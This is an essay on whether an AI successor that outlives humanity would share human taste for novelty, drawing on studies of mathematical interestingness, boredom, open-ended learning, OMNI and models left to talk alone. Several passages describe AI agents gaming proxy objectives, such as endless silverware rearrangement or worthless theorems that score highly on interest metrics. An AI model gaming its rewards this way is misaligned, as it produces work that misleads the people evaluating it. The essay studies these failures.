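Yudkowsky's example of a deep insight comes from the Rubik's Cube. A novice who works on a scrambled Cube for long enough learns short sequences of turns that move a few pieces and leave the rest alone. She may also discover *parity*. A quarter turn of one face cycles four corner pieces and four edge pieces. Cycling four pieces takes three swaps, so every turn amounts to six swaps. Any series of turns therefore amounts to an even number of swaps, so it can't swap two pieces and leave everything else in place. The same idea applies to other puzzles, such as the sliding puzzle with fifteen numbered tiles, where it shows that nobody can swap two tiles and get all the others back where they were.

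Yudkowsky calls an insight deep when it makes many later problems easier. He thinks someone who has solved a Rubik's Cube would find it easier to invent group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. People learn less from a second Cube than from the first, and he doubts that even a four-dimensional one would add anything as basic as parity.

That is a good account of what the multiplication table lacks. However, it makes an insight's depth depend on which problems come later. For people, those problems include other puzzles, group theory and physics, but if a successor spent its time weighing sand, its deep insights would be whatever sped up the weighing.

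### What mathematicians say they value

The English number theorist G. H. Hardy gave the best-known answer in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940). He wanted a theorem to be general and deep, and its proof to be unexpected and economical. As an example of what he didn't want, he noted that 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089) are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of themselves written backward, apart from obvious cases such as 3333 and 3300. He thought this fact was fine for a puzzle column but of little interest to a mathematician.

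Other mathematicians put more weight on links between distant fields, or on *fruitfulness*, a result's power to lead to further results. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also lists unexpected real-world usefulness. Hardy, by contrast, prized mathematics for having no use.

Novelty measures capture some of these qualities better than others. Compression progress captures generality and links between fields best. A general theorem replaces a long list of special cases with one statement. A link between two fields lets an agent store what it knows about both in fewer bits than it would need to store them separately. Descartes's coordinates, for example, turned questions about curves into questions about equations. But a routine generalization can also save a few bits, and Gangloff gives dull generalizations as an example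 of results that are new but not interesting.

Surprise in bits has little to do with the surprise that mathematicians enjoy. If experts give a conjecture a 1% chance of being true, a proof of it carries only 6.6 bits. Mathematicians would value the proof because they would have to correct whatever had made them so confident that it was false, and the formula doesn't measure how much they would have to revise. Fruitfulness is even harder to measure because it depends on results that nobody has yet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's expected future progress comes closest, but it counts progress on anything, including encrypted zeros.

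*Compression is all you need* (2026) offers a measure closer to logical depth. It shortens a theorem and its proof as far as existing definitions allow, then divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement, so a short statement with a long proof scores high. The paper notes that this isn't enough, because one can write down a huge family of similar theorems, one for each value of a number *k*, that all score well but are only logical curiosities. It suggests also counting how useful a theorem is for building others. Gangloff has two simpler objections: a routine calculation can be very long, and Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

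People who grade problems tend to look at what mathematicians have done. The research organization Epoch AI keeps a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI systems, and its *About FrontierMath* explains how it sorts them into four grades. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area but probably get little attention outside it. These grades would be hard to apply to an AI successor's problems, because no human teams would have worked on them.

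### Programs that choose

Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis at Stanford, was a famous early attempt to make a machine choose its own mathematics. It started with about a hundred basic concepts, mostly about sets, and 243 rules of thumb. AM used some of the rules to choose what to try next, such as looking for a broader version of a concept that had very few examples. It used others to rate how interesting something was. It rated a property as dull if everything or nothing had it, and a concept as more interesting if it had reached that concept by two different routes.

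One of AM's rules was to take an operation and study the inputs that give extreme results. When AM applied this rule to listing a number's divisors, it picked out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM then conjectured from examples that every number is a product of primes in only one way, and it also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture.

After that, AM found little of note. Lenat blamed his rules, which he had written with sets in mind. AM could invent new concepts but not new rules for judging them. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown added another explanation. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, which has close ties to mathematics, so small changes often produced something meaningful. As the programs grew longer, small changes mostly produced junk.

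The computer scientists Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a harsher criticism the same year. They argued that Lenat's written account didn't match the program, and that some of AM's impressive steps seemed to depend on rules written specifically for them. If so, AM's sense of what was interesting was largely Lenat's own, and it stopped working a short way beyond the mathematics he had in mind when he wrote the program.

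Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to have a machine learn such rules. Their system starts from a few definitions, combines them into new concepts and conjectures, and passes the conjectures to an automatic prover. A short program scores how interesting each new concept is, and the system uses the scores to choose its next step. A language model wrote many versions of this scoring program and kept improving the best ones. The researchers judged each version by how many of 180 concepts and statements from a number theory textbook the system found in a minute when using it.

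Starting from addition, multiplication, divisibility and a few other basics, a system that chose at random found 4.4 textbook items on average. A hand-written novelty rule from an earlier program, HR, found 5.1, hardly better than chance. The best hand-written rule favored concepts that took few steps to construct, and it found 8.6. The learned programs found 22 to 24, including powers and primes.

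They had weaknesses similar to AM's. The best one gave equality too much weight, so the system produced many redundant or empty statements. By the time it discovered the primes, it had so many other concepts that it seldom did anything useful with the primes. It also found few of the textbook's conjectures. Still, a machine learned a rule of interest that led toward human mathematics, because people rewarded it for reaching the contents of a human textbook. The rule for novelty made almost no progress.

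### Predicting what people single out

Gangloff first looked at which theorems mathematicians single out. Mathlib is a large library of theorems written in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Its contributors list the main results at the top of each file, and Gangloff counted 3,205 theorems in these lists. Other theorems appear on lists such as "100 theorems", or have a name, like Fermat's little theorem. Gangloff measured 15 features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof, the length of the chain of earlier results it depends on and the number of subfields its proof draws on. All 15 can be measured once somebody has proved the theorem.

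The test compares the scores of two theorems from the same subfield, one that people singled out and one that they didn't. The combined features scored the singled-out theorem higher in 78% of pairs when it was a main result and 83% when it was listed or named, compared with 50% for guessing. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which researchers have used by itself as a measure of interest, scored it higher in 67 to 69% of pairs.

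Gangloff also found that people agree more than one might expect. A single set of feature weights kept at least 91% of the above-chance predictive power of each group's own weights. Algebraists and probabilists didn't seem to have distinct tastes, though individual authors showed small, stable differences. The shared weights favor theorems that are new relative to the rest of the library, and proofs that are long for their statements and rest on many earlier results from several subfields. They count against theorems to whose statements a language model assigns low probability. That probability depends more on the wording of the formal statement than on the fact it expresses, so the result doesn't directly test Schmidhuber's or anyone else's theory, but it fits the idea that people prefer new things in familiar terms.

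Surprisingly, counting how often later theorems used a theorem did not improve the predictions once the other features were included, perhaps because a lemma can be useful thousands of times even if nobody finds it interesting. For definitions, however, later use predicted which ones people singled out better than anything measurable at the start. That makes sense, since the point of a definition is what one can do with it, but it also means that nobody can reliably score a new definition on the day it appears.

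Weights from Mathlib also predicted which theorems people had put on the "100 theorems" list in another library, Metamath, but did worse than chance on elementary laws with names, such as the commutative law. Gangloff also tested whether the features could tell a good theorem from its close relatives, by having a language model write dull variants of 1,467 theorems. Without hints from the surrounding text, the features picked the original only 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing.

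Gangloff grants that everyone in the data is a human doing mathematics today, so the agreement might come from a shared education. The features also describe theorems that people had already thought worth formalizing. A successor that optimized for these features could score highly with worthless theorems. For example, it could translate the 549-move chess win into a theorem about whole numbers with a short statement and an enormously long proof.

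### How people and language models rate problems

Another approach is to ask a language model how interesting a problem is. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino et al., 2025) compared the ratings of 12 models with those of 63 people who had some college mathematics. Each person rated ten high-school competition problems, or variants of them, for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100, after thinking about each for at least a minute. Depending on the model, its ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings of interest. Ratings from one half of the participants accounted for about 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models matched people roughly as well as another group of people would. The study used only 18 problems, one of which was to add 28 and 13, so some of the agreement may have been easy to reach.

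People also disagreed with one another about a given problem, while most models gave similar answers each time the researchers asked. People's ratings of interest were only moderately related to their ratings of difficulty, but the two were very closely related for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers also surveyed 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about what makes a problem interesting, such as a simple and elegant statement. The contestants' answers to each question ranged from "not important" to "very important", while most models, asked 50 times, used only one or two of the options.

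In the last experiment, three of the models wrote a total of 90 problems. The researchers removed the faulty ones, and 30 new participants rated the rest without knowing where they came from. The average rating was about 60 for each model's problems. So models can write problems that interest people, at least when asked for interesting competition problems. But models whose ratings agreed with people's on human-written problems didn't reliably agree with them on the model-written ones. The highest correlation with human ratings was 0.34, which could be chance.

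This is the study's most worrying result for the hopeful argument, because a successor would mostly judge problems that no human wrote. The sample is small, and newer models might do better than the ones tested, which date from 2025 or earlier.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most came from one fixed procedure, using about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved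 hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that only 127 of the solved problems came with code that lets a computer check the logic. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians will need years to check the rest.

Many mathematicians cared a great deal about the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The most celebrated result concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out. It does not prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it rules out zeros in a whole strip where mathematicians had been unable to do so. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would instantly get a Fields Medal, the most famous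 prize in mathematics.

Steven Strogatz, an applied mathematician, was amazed by a new limit on how fast the work of multiplying large tables of numbers has to grow with their size. Scott Aaronson wrote about the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of what computers can approximate. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, has worked toward proving the conjecture for as long as he has known her.

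Knowing whether a conjecture is true can be valuable even if nobody understands the proof. Many computer science papers assume the Unique Games Conjecture, and a correct proof of it would establish all the results that depend on it at once.

Others said that the AI solutions lacked much of what makes these problems interesting. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) quotes Jordana Cepelewicz, the mathematics editor of Quanta Magazine, who said that people pose problems less for their answers than because the problems are "interesting journeys". Struggling with a problem produces tools, detours and new questions, but the AI models "just skip to the end". Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, wrote in *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians get credit for solving problems, but that solved problems are only a proxy for new understanding, which is what matters.

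OpenAI had earlier claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Afterward, 28 Fields medalists made a similar complaint in an open letter, which more than 8,000 colleagues have signed. The Indian Express' *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, denied that the release advances the subject at all.

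The manuscripts were often hard to learn from. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who found one of his favorite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". People who care about a problem usually get something from its solution too, but he got nothing from this one. Perhaps a patient explanation would change his mind. OpenAI has promised money for workshops on understanding the results, and a proof that looks like gibberish in October may look beautiful after a few years of work. It might also turn out to be a long calculation with no idea behind it, like the chess endings.

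The same result can also interest some groups more than others. In late October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. This is part of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize. But Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) notes that many physicists find the question of little relevance, because the theory already makes predictions that match their data. OpenAI was still keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it.

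The release is weaker evidence for step 3 of the hopeful argument than the excitement suggests, because the model didn't choose its questions. The roughly 4,000 problems were open problems from the mathematical literature, and people had often worked on them for decades, so we already knew they interested humans. The company then chose which answers to publish. Proving the Unique Games Conjecture shows that a model can answer a question that fascinates people, but a curious successor would need to come up with such a question, or with something equally good that no human had thought of.

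*First Proof Second Batch* (2026), part of a project in which mathematicians assess AI-written proofs, ranks finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions at least equal to proving the conjectures. It also states that nobody on the project has a concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can do this. The need for such a test may grow. The Week reports that some researchers have stopped putting open conjectures at the end of their papers so that bots can't scrape them. If many do the same, AI companies will have fewer human questions to give their models and more reason to let the models choose their own.

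## What humans count as new, and whether an AI trained on human writing would agree

A model that chose its own questions would need a way to tell whether a question was new. Everything is new in some respects and old in others. The sum of 28 and 13 is a different problem from the sum of 29 and 13, but anyone who has done the first would learn nothing from the second. The *standard of sameness* is how different two things must be before an agent counts the second as new. If an agent measures newness by information gain, whoever picks the question also picks this standard, so an agent that asks what each grain of sand weighs will count every grain as new.

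### Boredom at the middle level

Yudkowsky discusses what humans count as new in his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom*. He lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness among the few qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. People don't get bored with breathing some 20,000 times a day, but they would get bored with playing one level of *Super Mario Bros.* forever, even if the colors changed slightly on each attempt.

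Yudkowsky explains this by the level at which the repetition happens. Some repeated activities, such as breathing and cell division, are so simple that nobody could avoid repeating them, and other activities depend on them. Others, such as thinking, are so general that they leave room for countless particular activities. A scientist who got bored with changing her mind in response to evidence, and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum, would be bored with the wrong thing. He thinks we should look for novelty between these extremes, in activities where we can learn something our earlier insights don't cover.

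To show how much novelty depends on the level of detail, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game because every game is different. Then it gains the ability to watch its own code run, and it sees itself score a position, sort the moves, take the best one and start again in every game. The games haven't changed, but now they all look the same to it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen to people who learn how minds work, because understanding a process in outline doesn't force anyone to watch each step. He also says he is describing how boredom should work over a very long future. The emotion people actually have probably responds to cruder signals, such as how predictable something is and how much effort it takes.

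An agent with a finer standard for what counts as new would live very differently. Suppose a level takes ten minutes and a player counts it as new whenever the sky is a different shade. An ordinary screen can show about 16.8 million colors, so she could play for 319 years without repeating herself by her own standard. If she also counts the color of the ground, she could play for more than five billion years. Anyone watching would say she was doing the same thing over and over.

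Yudkowsky applies this to aliens. If they counted smaller differences as new than we do, most of their civilization would seem to us to be doing one thing over and over. If they counted only larger differences, they might look at a single day in one person's life and see no reason to look at anyone else. Their own culture would seem chaotic to us, because they would drop each game before anybody got good at it. Only if the two standards were similar would the civilizations be "mutually worthy of tourism". Each new piece of alien art would then look skillful by a standard we recognized and unlike anything we had seen.

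Standards for what counts as new can also differ in kind. A wine taster and a typographer both notice tiny differences, but in different things. In the essay on curiosity discussed at the start, If Anyone Builds It describes an AI that wants 200 unrelated things. Among them are an inhuman sort of symmetry and code that uses memory elegantly, a taste left over from training, when it was useful for something else. Such an AI might see no difference between two poems of equal length, yet delight in a thousand ways of storing one of them. Its standard would be no finer or coarser than ours, but we would still have no reason to take an interest in what it found new.

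### People who like repetition

The first reply to Yudkowsky's essay, from a commenter the others call Robin, asked whether he had described the human idea of boredom or only his own. Robin argued that plenty of people are happy to keep succeeding in the same way, and that when they do want novelty, such as a new car every year, it is often for status rather than to learn anything. Another commenter pointed to people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and to the popularity of bowling. Because people who need ever more complex fun will use far more energy than people who like to bowl, he suggested that it might be fair to split the universe's resources evenly between the two groups and let the bowlers' half last longer.

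One defender answered that most of these lives do change from year to year, and that the people living them would find a world as static as a video game level unbearable. That seems right, since no two races in *Mario Kart* are identical and people go bowling partly for the company. But people can keep enjoying some things without learning anything from them. Another commenter noted that eating strawberries every six months may not be quite as good as the first time but doesn't obviously keep getting worse, because interest in a thing comes back after a break.

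People may also overestimate how dull repetition is. In *Enjoy It Again* (2019), the psychologist Ed O'Brien had people go through a museum exhibit, a film or a game once. Some then did it again, while others only predicted how much they would enjoy doing so. Those who repeated it enjoyed it more than the others expected to. O'Brien suggests that people miss more the first time than they realize. Yudkowsky could therefore argue that the result supports his view, since a second visit with something left to learn isn't a mere repeat.

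So the standard of sameness varies between people, and one person's standard varies between a Monday and a holiday. Yudkowsky's version is easier to defend as a proposal about what would be good over billions of years than as a description of what people like now. This slightly strengthens the case that humans could value the successor's interests, because they wouldn't automatically reject a repetitive world. The support is limited, though, because the bowlers were defending a modest pleasure within a varied life, not a galaxy filled with bowling.

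### Moderate novelty

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more as those things become less familiar or less predictable, but only up to a point, after which liking falls. The writer Gwern Branwen has gathered dozens of studies and essays on this upside-down U curve in his *'novelty U-curve' directory*.

For *Predictability and Uncertainty in the Pleasure of Music* (2019), Benjamin Gold and colleagues used a computer model of musical expectation to calculate how surprising each excerpt was, with surprise defined as log₂(1/*p*), and asked 43 people how much they liked it. People liked excerpts of intermediate surprise best. A second group of 27 heard each excerpt seven times and showed the same preference, though repetition lowered their ratings overall.

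The pattern also appears in babies and monkeys. In *The Goldilocks Effect* (2012), Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed seven- and eight-month-old babies sequences of events on a screen. The babies were most likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. In 2022, a group that included Kidd reported a similar pattern in macaques, which got no reward for looking.

These are small laboratory studies, and Gold and colleagues describe earlier evidence on music as mixed. Still, the finding rules out some simple views of human interest, such as that people just seek surprise, since they would then like the most surprising music best. It also fits the idea, which Gold's group favors, that enjoyment increases with learning, much as Schmidhuber said of songs.

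Even if the successor's liking for music rose and fell with surprise exactly as ours does, it might not share our taste. How surprising a piece is depends on what the listener can already predict, so a mind that predicted far better than people do would find all human music too simple. The pieces it found moderately surprising, and so liked best, might sound like noise to us. A beginner and a professional jazz musician already have a mild version of this problem, although lessons can help the beginner narrow the gap.

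### Novelty for an observer

Researchers trying to build *open-ended* AI, meaning AI that keeps inventing things, had difficulty defining their goal because they had to say what counts as new. Olivier Sigaud and colleagues, in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), stress that novelty is "a property relative to an observer". One observer may count something as new that another finds too similar to what came before. Sigaud's group calls a process open-ended for an observer if, however long it has been running, it will later produce something new to that observer. The observer can be a person or an algorithm.

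Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make the idea precise. An observer watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes later. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error in predicting item number *T* after seeing the first *t* items, and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable:

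novel: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is some *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

learnable: E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*

Under this definition, an observer who stopped learning today would always meet something harder to predict later, while seeing more would always improve the predictions of an observer who kept learning. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) has since adopted essentially the same definition.

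A television showing random noise doesn't meet the definition because it isn't novel. Once the observer has learned that every picture is equally likely, later pictures are no harder to predict on average. A television that switches to an unrelated kind of picture whenever the channel changes doesn't meet it either, because the old channels give no clue about the next and so it isn't learnable. The definition also excludes the *Mario* player if the shades of sky are random. If the shades followed more and more intricate rules, they would meet the definition for an observer who cared about shades, while everyone else would still see the same level.

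Hughes and colleagues leave interestingness out of their definition because the observer's way of scoring errors takes its place. The interesting features are whichever ones the observer chooses to predict. They use a system that designs aircraft to illustrate how novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. A mouse may find the designs novel but can't learn anything from them. An aerospace engineering student finds them both novel and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of aerospace understands them perfectly and finds nothing new.

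Humans could easily become unable to learn from a successor's work, even if they shared its taste. Hughes and colleagues give the example of someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles. Each article is new and helps with later ones until the reader's memory fills up. After that, the reader learns less, because a person who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with any calculus article that relies on it. A superhuman AI with more memory might judge its own work open-ended long after people had stopped finding it so. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that human observers should have priority when safety is at stake.

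Their best example of a machine that people found open-ended is AlphaGo, whose moves were new to professionals, who could then learn from them. They explain that this worked largely because humans had invented the game. This gives the hopeful argument some support, but only if the successor chooses to play our games.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

If novelty depends on the observer, a designer who wants machines to pursue what interests humans needs a human observer, but people are too slow to judge millions of tasks. OMNI (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), the method that Schmidhuber and Herrmann doubted would keep working, uses a language model instead. It was designed for cases where the formulas fail. An agent rewarded for learning progress, meaning improvement in its success rate, can spend forever learning to rearrange silverware into slightly new configurations.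 Each arrangement takes some learning, so the formula rewards it as if it were a different task. *OMNI* argues that people have written so much about what they find interesting or boring that a language model trained on this writing can distinguish the two.

They tested the idea in three simulated worlds. In Crafter, a simple relative of the game *Minecraft*, they chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, mostly repeats such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. One agent practiced tasks at random, and another practiced those on which it was making progress. The OMNI agent did the same as the second, but practiced a task a thousandth as often if GPT-3, a language model, labeled it boring. An agent counted as having learned a task once it succeeded at least 20% of the time.

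After 100 million steps, the OMNI agent had learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for an agent trained on learning progress alone and 3 for one that practiced tasks at random. Counting the boring tasks too, it had learned 82, compared with 55 and 4. In this experiment, a human-like standard of sameness helped the agent learn more tasks, including more of the repeats it mostly ignored, presumably because an agent that can reliably find wood can find it seven times.

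In a second world, BabyAI, the 1,364 possible tasks were chains of up to five instructions for the agent to follow. OMNI learned 8, learning progress 4 and random practice 1. In the third, a realistic simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 suggested OMNI's tasks itself, such as slicing a potato. OMNI learned 13 tasks, learning progress 2 and random practice none. This last comparison is weak evidence about taste, because the other two agents drew their tasks at random and most of those were too hard.

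The results show that a language model can recognize near-duplicates, but not that it shares human taste more broadly, because no panel of people rated the tasks. The researchers decided which tasks in Crafter were boring, and they mostly chose repeats that differed only in a number, such as collecting 6 wood and collecting 7 wood. A hand-written rule could have caught those. The model also did well on compound tasks and on tasks that were the same under another name. The hard cases are ones where people themselves disagree about whether something is more of the same, such as the ten-thousandth competent proof about graphs.

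Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed the fixed list of tasks. Their language model proposes a task in words, then writes the code for a small simulated world in which a robot can practice it. A second check compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and rejects it if it isn't interestingly new. The system ran for 200 rounds, starting from three simple tasks and assuming that the robot learned everything. The tasks progressed from crossing bridges to kicking balls past moving obstacles, fetching objects across several rooms and operating buttons and levers. In one shorter run with real training, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected one.

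Versions of the system without the model's judgment of interest, or without a memory of past tasks, produced significantly less variety. But the main measure of progress counted a task only if a language model rated it interesting, which favored the system that used a language model to choose tasks. Fifty people in the study judged whether the robot had completed its task, and they agreed with the system 72.7% of the time. That figure doesn't measure whether the tasks interested them.

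Zhang and colleagues expect any model of human interest to develop faults once a system optimizes against it. A generator trained to produce whatever the model scores as interesting might eventually find things that score highly but don't interest people. They propose to keep correcting the model with new human judgments for as long as necessary, which a successor that outlived humanity couldn't do.

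### How closely the models match people

Hughes and colleagues, citing OMNI, write that language models capture human notions of interestingness. Until recently few people had tested this. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of 175 people with those of five models. Four were general-purpose models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and the fifth, Centaur, had extra training on the results of psychology experiments. Each model did the task 50 times.

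The task was an alchemy game. On each turn, the player chose one of six potions to brew, chose the ingredients in order, and learned only whether the recipe was right. Some potions needed two ingredients and others four, and some recipes shared hidden parts, so solving one helped with another. After a short practice, players had 144 turns to pursue whichever potions they liked. They earned nothing extra for learning recipes and didn't know they would be tested on all of them, so they learned mostly because they wanted to.

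People explored and learned gradually, and they differed from one another much more than separate runs of the same model did. Most of the models either found one recipe that worked and kept brewing that potion, or did surprisingly badly. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as university students would, helped only a little. The result held when Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves or nonsense words, and when a later model, GPT-5.4, played the original version on a screen as the human participants had.

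A model that repeats its one successful potion for a hundred turns doesn't show the boredom a person would, but the repetition may not reflect its taste either. Companies train these models to complete tasks successfully, so a model may treat each correct brew as the goal of the game, even if the instructions leave the goal open. Molinaro and colleagues say that their findings still need confirmation in practical settings. The result matters for OMNI anyway, because it relies on a model to choose what to learn next, and models in this game chose differently from people.

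Other comparisons find more agreement on average but less variety. In the study of how interesting people find mathematics problems, Mishra and colleagues found that only one model, Mistral 7B Instruct, spread its ratings roughly as people did. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and GPT-4o agreed closely about which images were interesting, but both called nearly all of them interesting, so they had little to disagree about.

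### Whether a successor would inherit our boredom

John David Pressman, who writes about AI and its risks, expects AI successors to get bored in a way that we would recognize. Language models predict each word from the words before it, so they can get stuck in loops where each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. He argues that anyone who builds an agent from such a model therefore has to include something that breaks loops. He suggests that human boredom may be much the same mechanism working over several timescales, from a repeated word to a repeated year, or that it could be a drive to explore more whenever learning slows down. Either way, he thinks any design that works will need a version of it.

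He puts the chance at about 90%, and leaves the other 10% partly for kinds of boredom that humans wouldn't value. He advises readers to take such numbers seriously but not literally. The figure is one input to his separate estimate of how valuable a successor would be. He also argues that AI minds are turning out less alien than people once feared. Models trained separately on data about the same world tend to develop similar internal representations, similar enough that researchers can translate between them without matched examples.

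Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a successor to be bored by what bores us, if it feels boredom at all. In *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, from If Anyone Builds It, they answer people who think an AI would tire of making titanium cubes by saying that it will have "its own weird mix of motivations". They come closer to Pressman in allowing that language models might come to want curiosity for its own sake, as humans did after it began as a means of survival. But they also think an AI might replace such a drive with the value-of-information calculation described at the start, in which case it wouldn't waste time on puzzle games.

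I find Pressman convincing that a working successor would have some way out of loops, but not that it would judge repetition the way people do. A mechanism that watches for repeated words will stop a model from printing the same word forever, but it will let the *Mario* player continue for five billion years. Pressman needs a mechanism that notices repetition at the level people do, while his engineering argument only requires an agent to avoid loops that stop it from getting its work done.

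Similar internal representations support Pressman's case less than one might hope. Two minds that represent the world in similar ways can draw the same distinctions without caring about the same ones. A wine taster's friends, for example, can often taste a difference she points out and still buy the cheaper bottle. Pressman accepts that models with similar representations can have very different goals. His best reply is that models learn from human writing which distinctions people care about, as well as which ones exist. This is plausible, and OMNI's success with repeated tasks supports it, but a model can know what bores people without being bored by it.

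### What models do when left alone

We can also look at what present models do without a task. The best-known case is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, its May 2025 report on the model's behavior. Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other with almost no instructions, in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100% of them, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation on average. By the end, most conversations had moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or nearly blank messages.

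Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations drift toward from many starting points, and said that it hadn't trained the model to do this on purpose. In separate automated tests where the model had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations also reached this state within 50 turns.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist in Vienna, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google as agents in a continuous loop, with lasting memory and no assigned task. He ran each model three times and saw three kinds of behavior. Some agents planned and carried out projects over many rounds, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and others wrote philosophy about what they were. The behavior depended heavily on the model, and some models did the same kind of thing in every run.

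This gives the hopeful argument a little support. None of the copies of Claude turned to weighing sand, and a person could read any one of these conversations with interest, though not the two-hundredth about cosmic unity. Nearly every conversation returned to that subject, and the copies showed no sign of boredom with it. This looks like a loop on a longer timescale than the ones engineers usually fix. Along with the potions, it suggests that present models vary much less than people do when they choose for themselves.

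But all of this is weak evidence about a successor, in either direction. A company takes a model that has learned to imitate human writing and trains it further to play one character, a helpful assistant. The same system card reports that Claude Opus 4 tended to avoid harmful tasks when it could choose, which is what Anthropic trains its models to do. The character's interests may come from that later training as much as from the writing. Szeider's results also fit this explanation, since his six models presumably learned from much the same books and websites but did different things when left alone.

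The setup also influences the behavior. A machine left alone to reflect is an old theme in fiction, so a model that continues text in the expected style would write about its own consciousness whether or not the subject interested it. Two copies of one agreeable character also tend to accept each other's last remark and add to it, so a slight lean toward a topic can grow over 30 turns. Two people who share an interest can do this too, but other demands eventually interrupt them.

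A successor would probably differ from these models in ways that matter more than these findings. It would have had much more training, perhaps in worlds that other AIs had designed, and far longer to change its own preferences. None of these experiments tested whether a taste learned from human writing would survive such changes.

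## From interesting to valuable

Suppose a curious successor did make a rich future, with much that humans would find worth attending to. Step 4 of the hopeful argument is that this future would be valuable. Many people also believe that a future humans would find dull would be worth little. Either belief could be false even if the other were true. A successor could fill the galaxy with something fascinating and terrible, or with something that no human would find interesting but that was good for whoever lived there.

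Step 4 has exceptions. Plagues and civil wars deserve historians' attention, but nobody wants more of them. A successor that staged a million wars among conscious simulated people would give historians plenty to study and would still be committing an atrocity. So richness can add value to an otherwise tolerable future, but it can't make up for every harm.

The converse question, whether a future that bores humans could still be valuable, is harder to judge. It also matters more, because agents that pursue the usual novelty measures tend to make dull futures. Three imaginary successors help test it. The *noise-watcher* wants surprise and covers the galaxy with randomly flickering pixels. The *puzzle-builder* wants compression progress and makes devices that encrypt a million zeros and then reveal the key. The *theorem-lister* wants true statements it hasn't recorded before and prints them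 forever, including the trivial ones. Suppose each is as absorbed in its work as any physicist. Humans would find nothing to admire in the results, so if these futures have any value, it probably lies in the fascination itself.

### People who love pointless work

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, takes the most generous view of a dull life. He defines a person's good as whatever plan of life the person would choose after careful deliberation, which leaves the content of the plan open. He adds a psychological claim, the Aristotelian Principle, which holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their trained abilities, and enjoy it more as the abilities grow or the activity gets more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess.

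Rawls then imagines an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as a childhood aversion to company that leads the man to count grass to avoid people. But if it is the man's nature to enjoy only this, and nobody can feasibly change him, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good.

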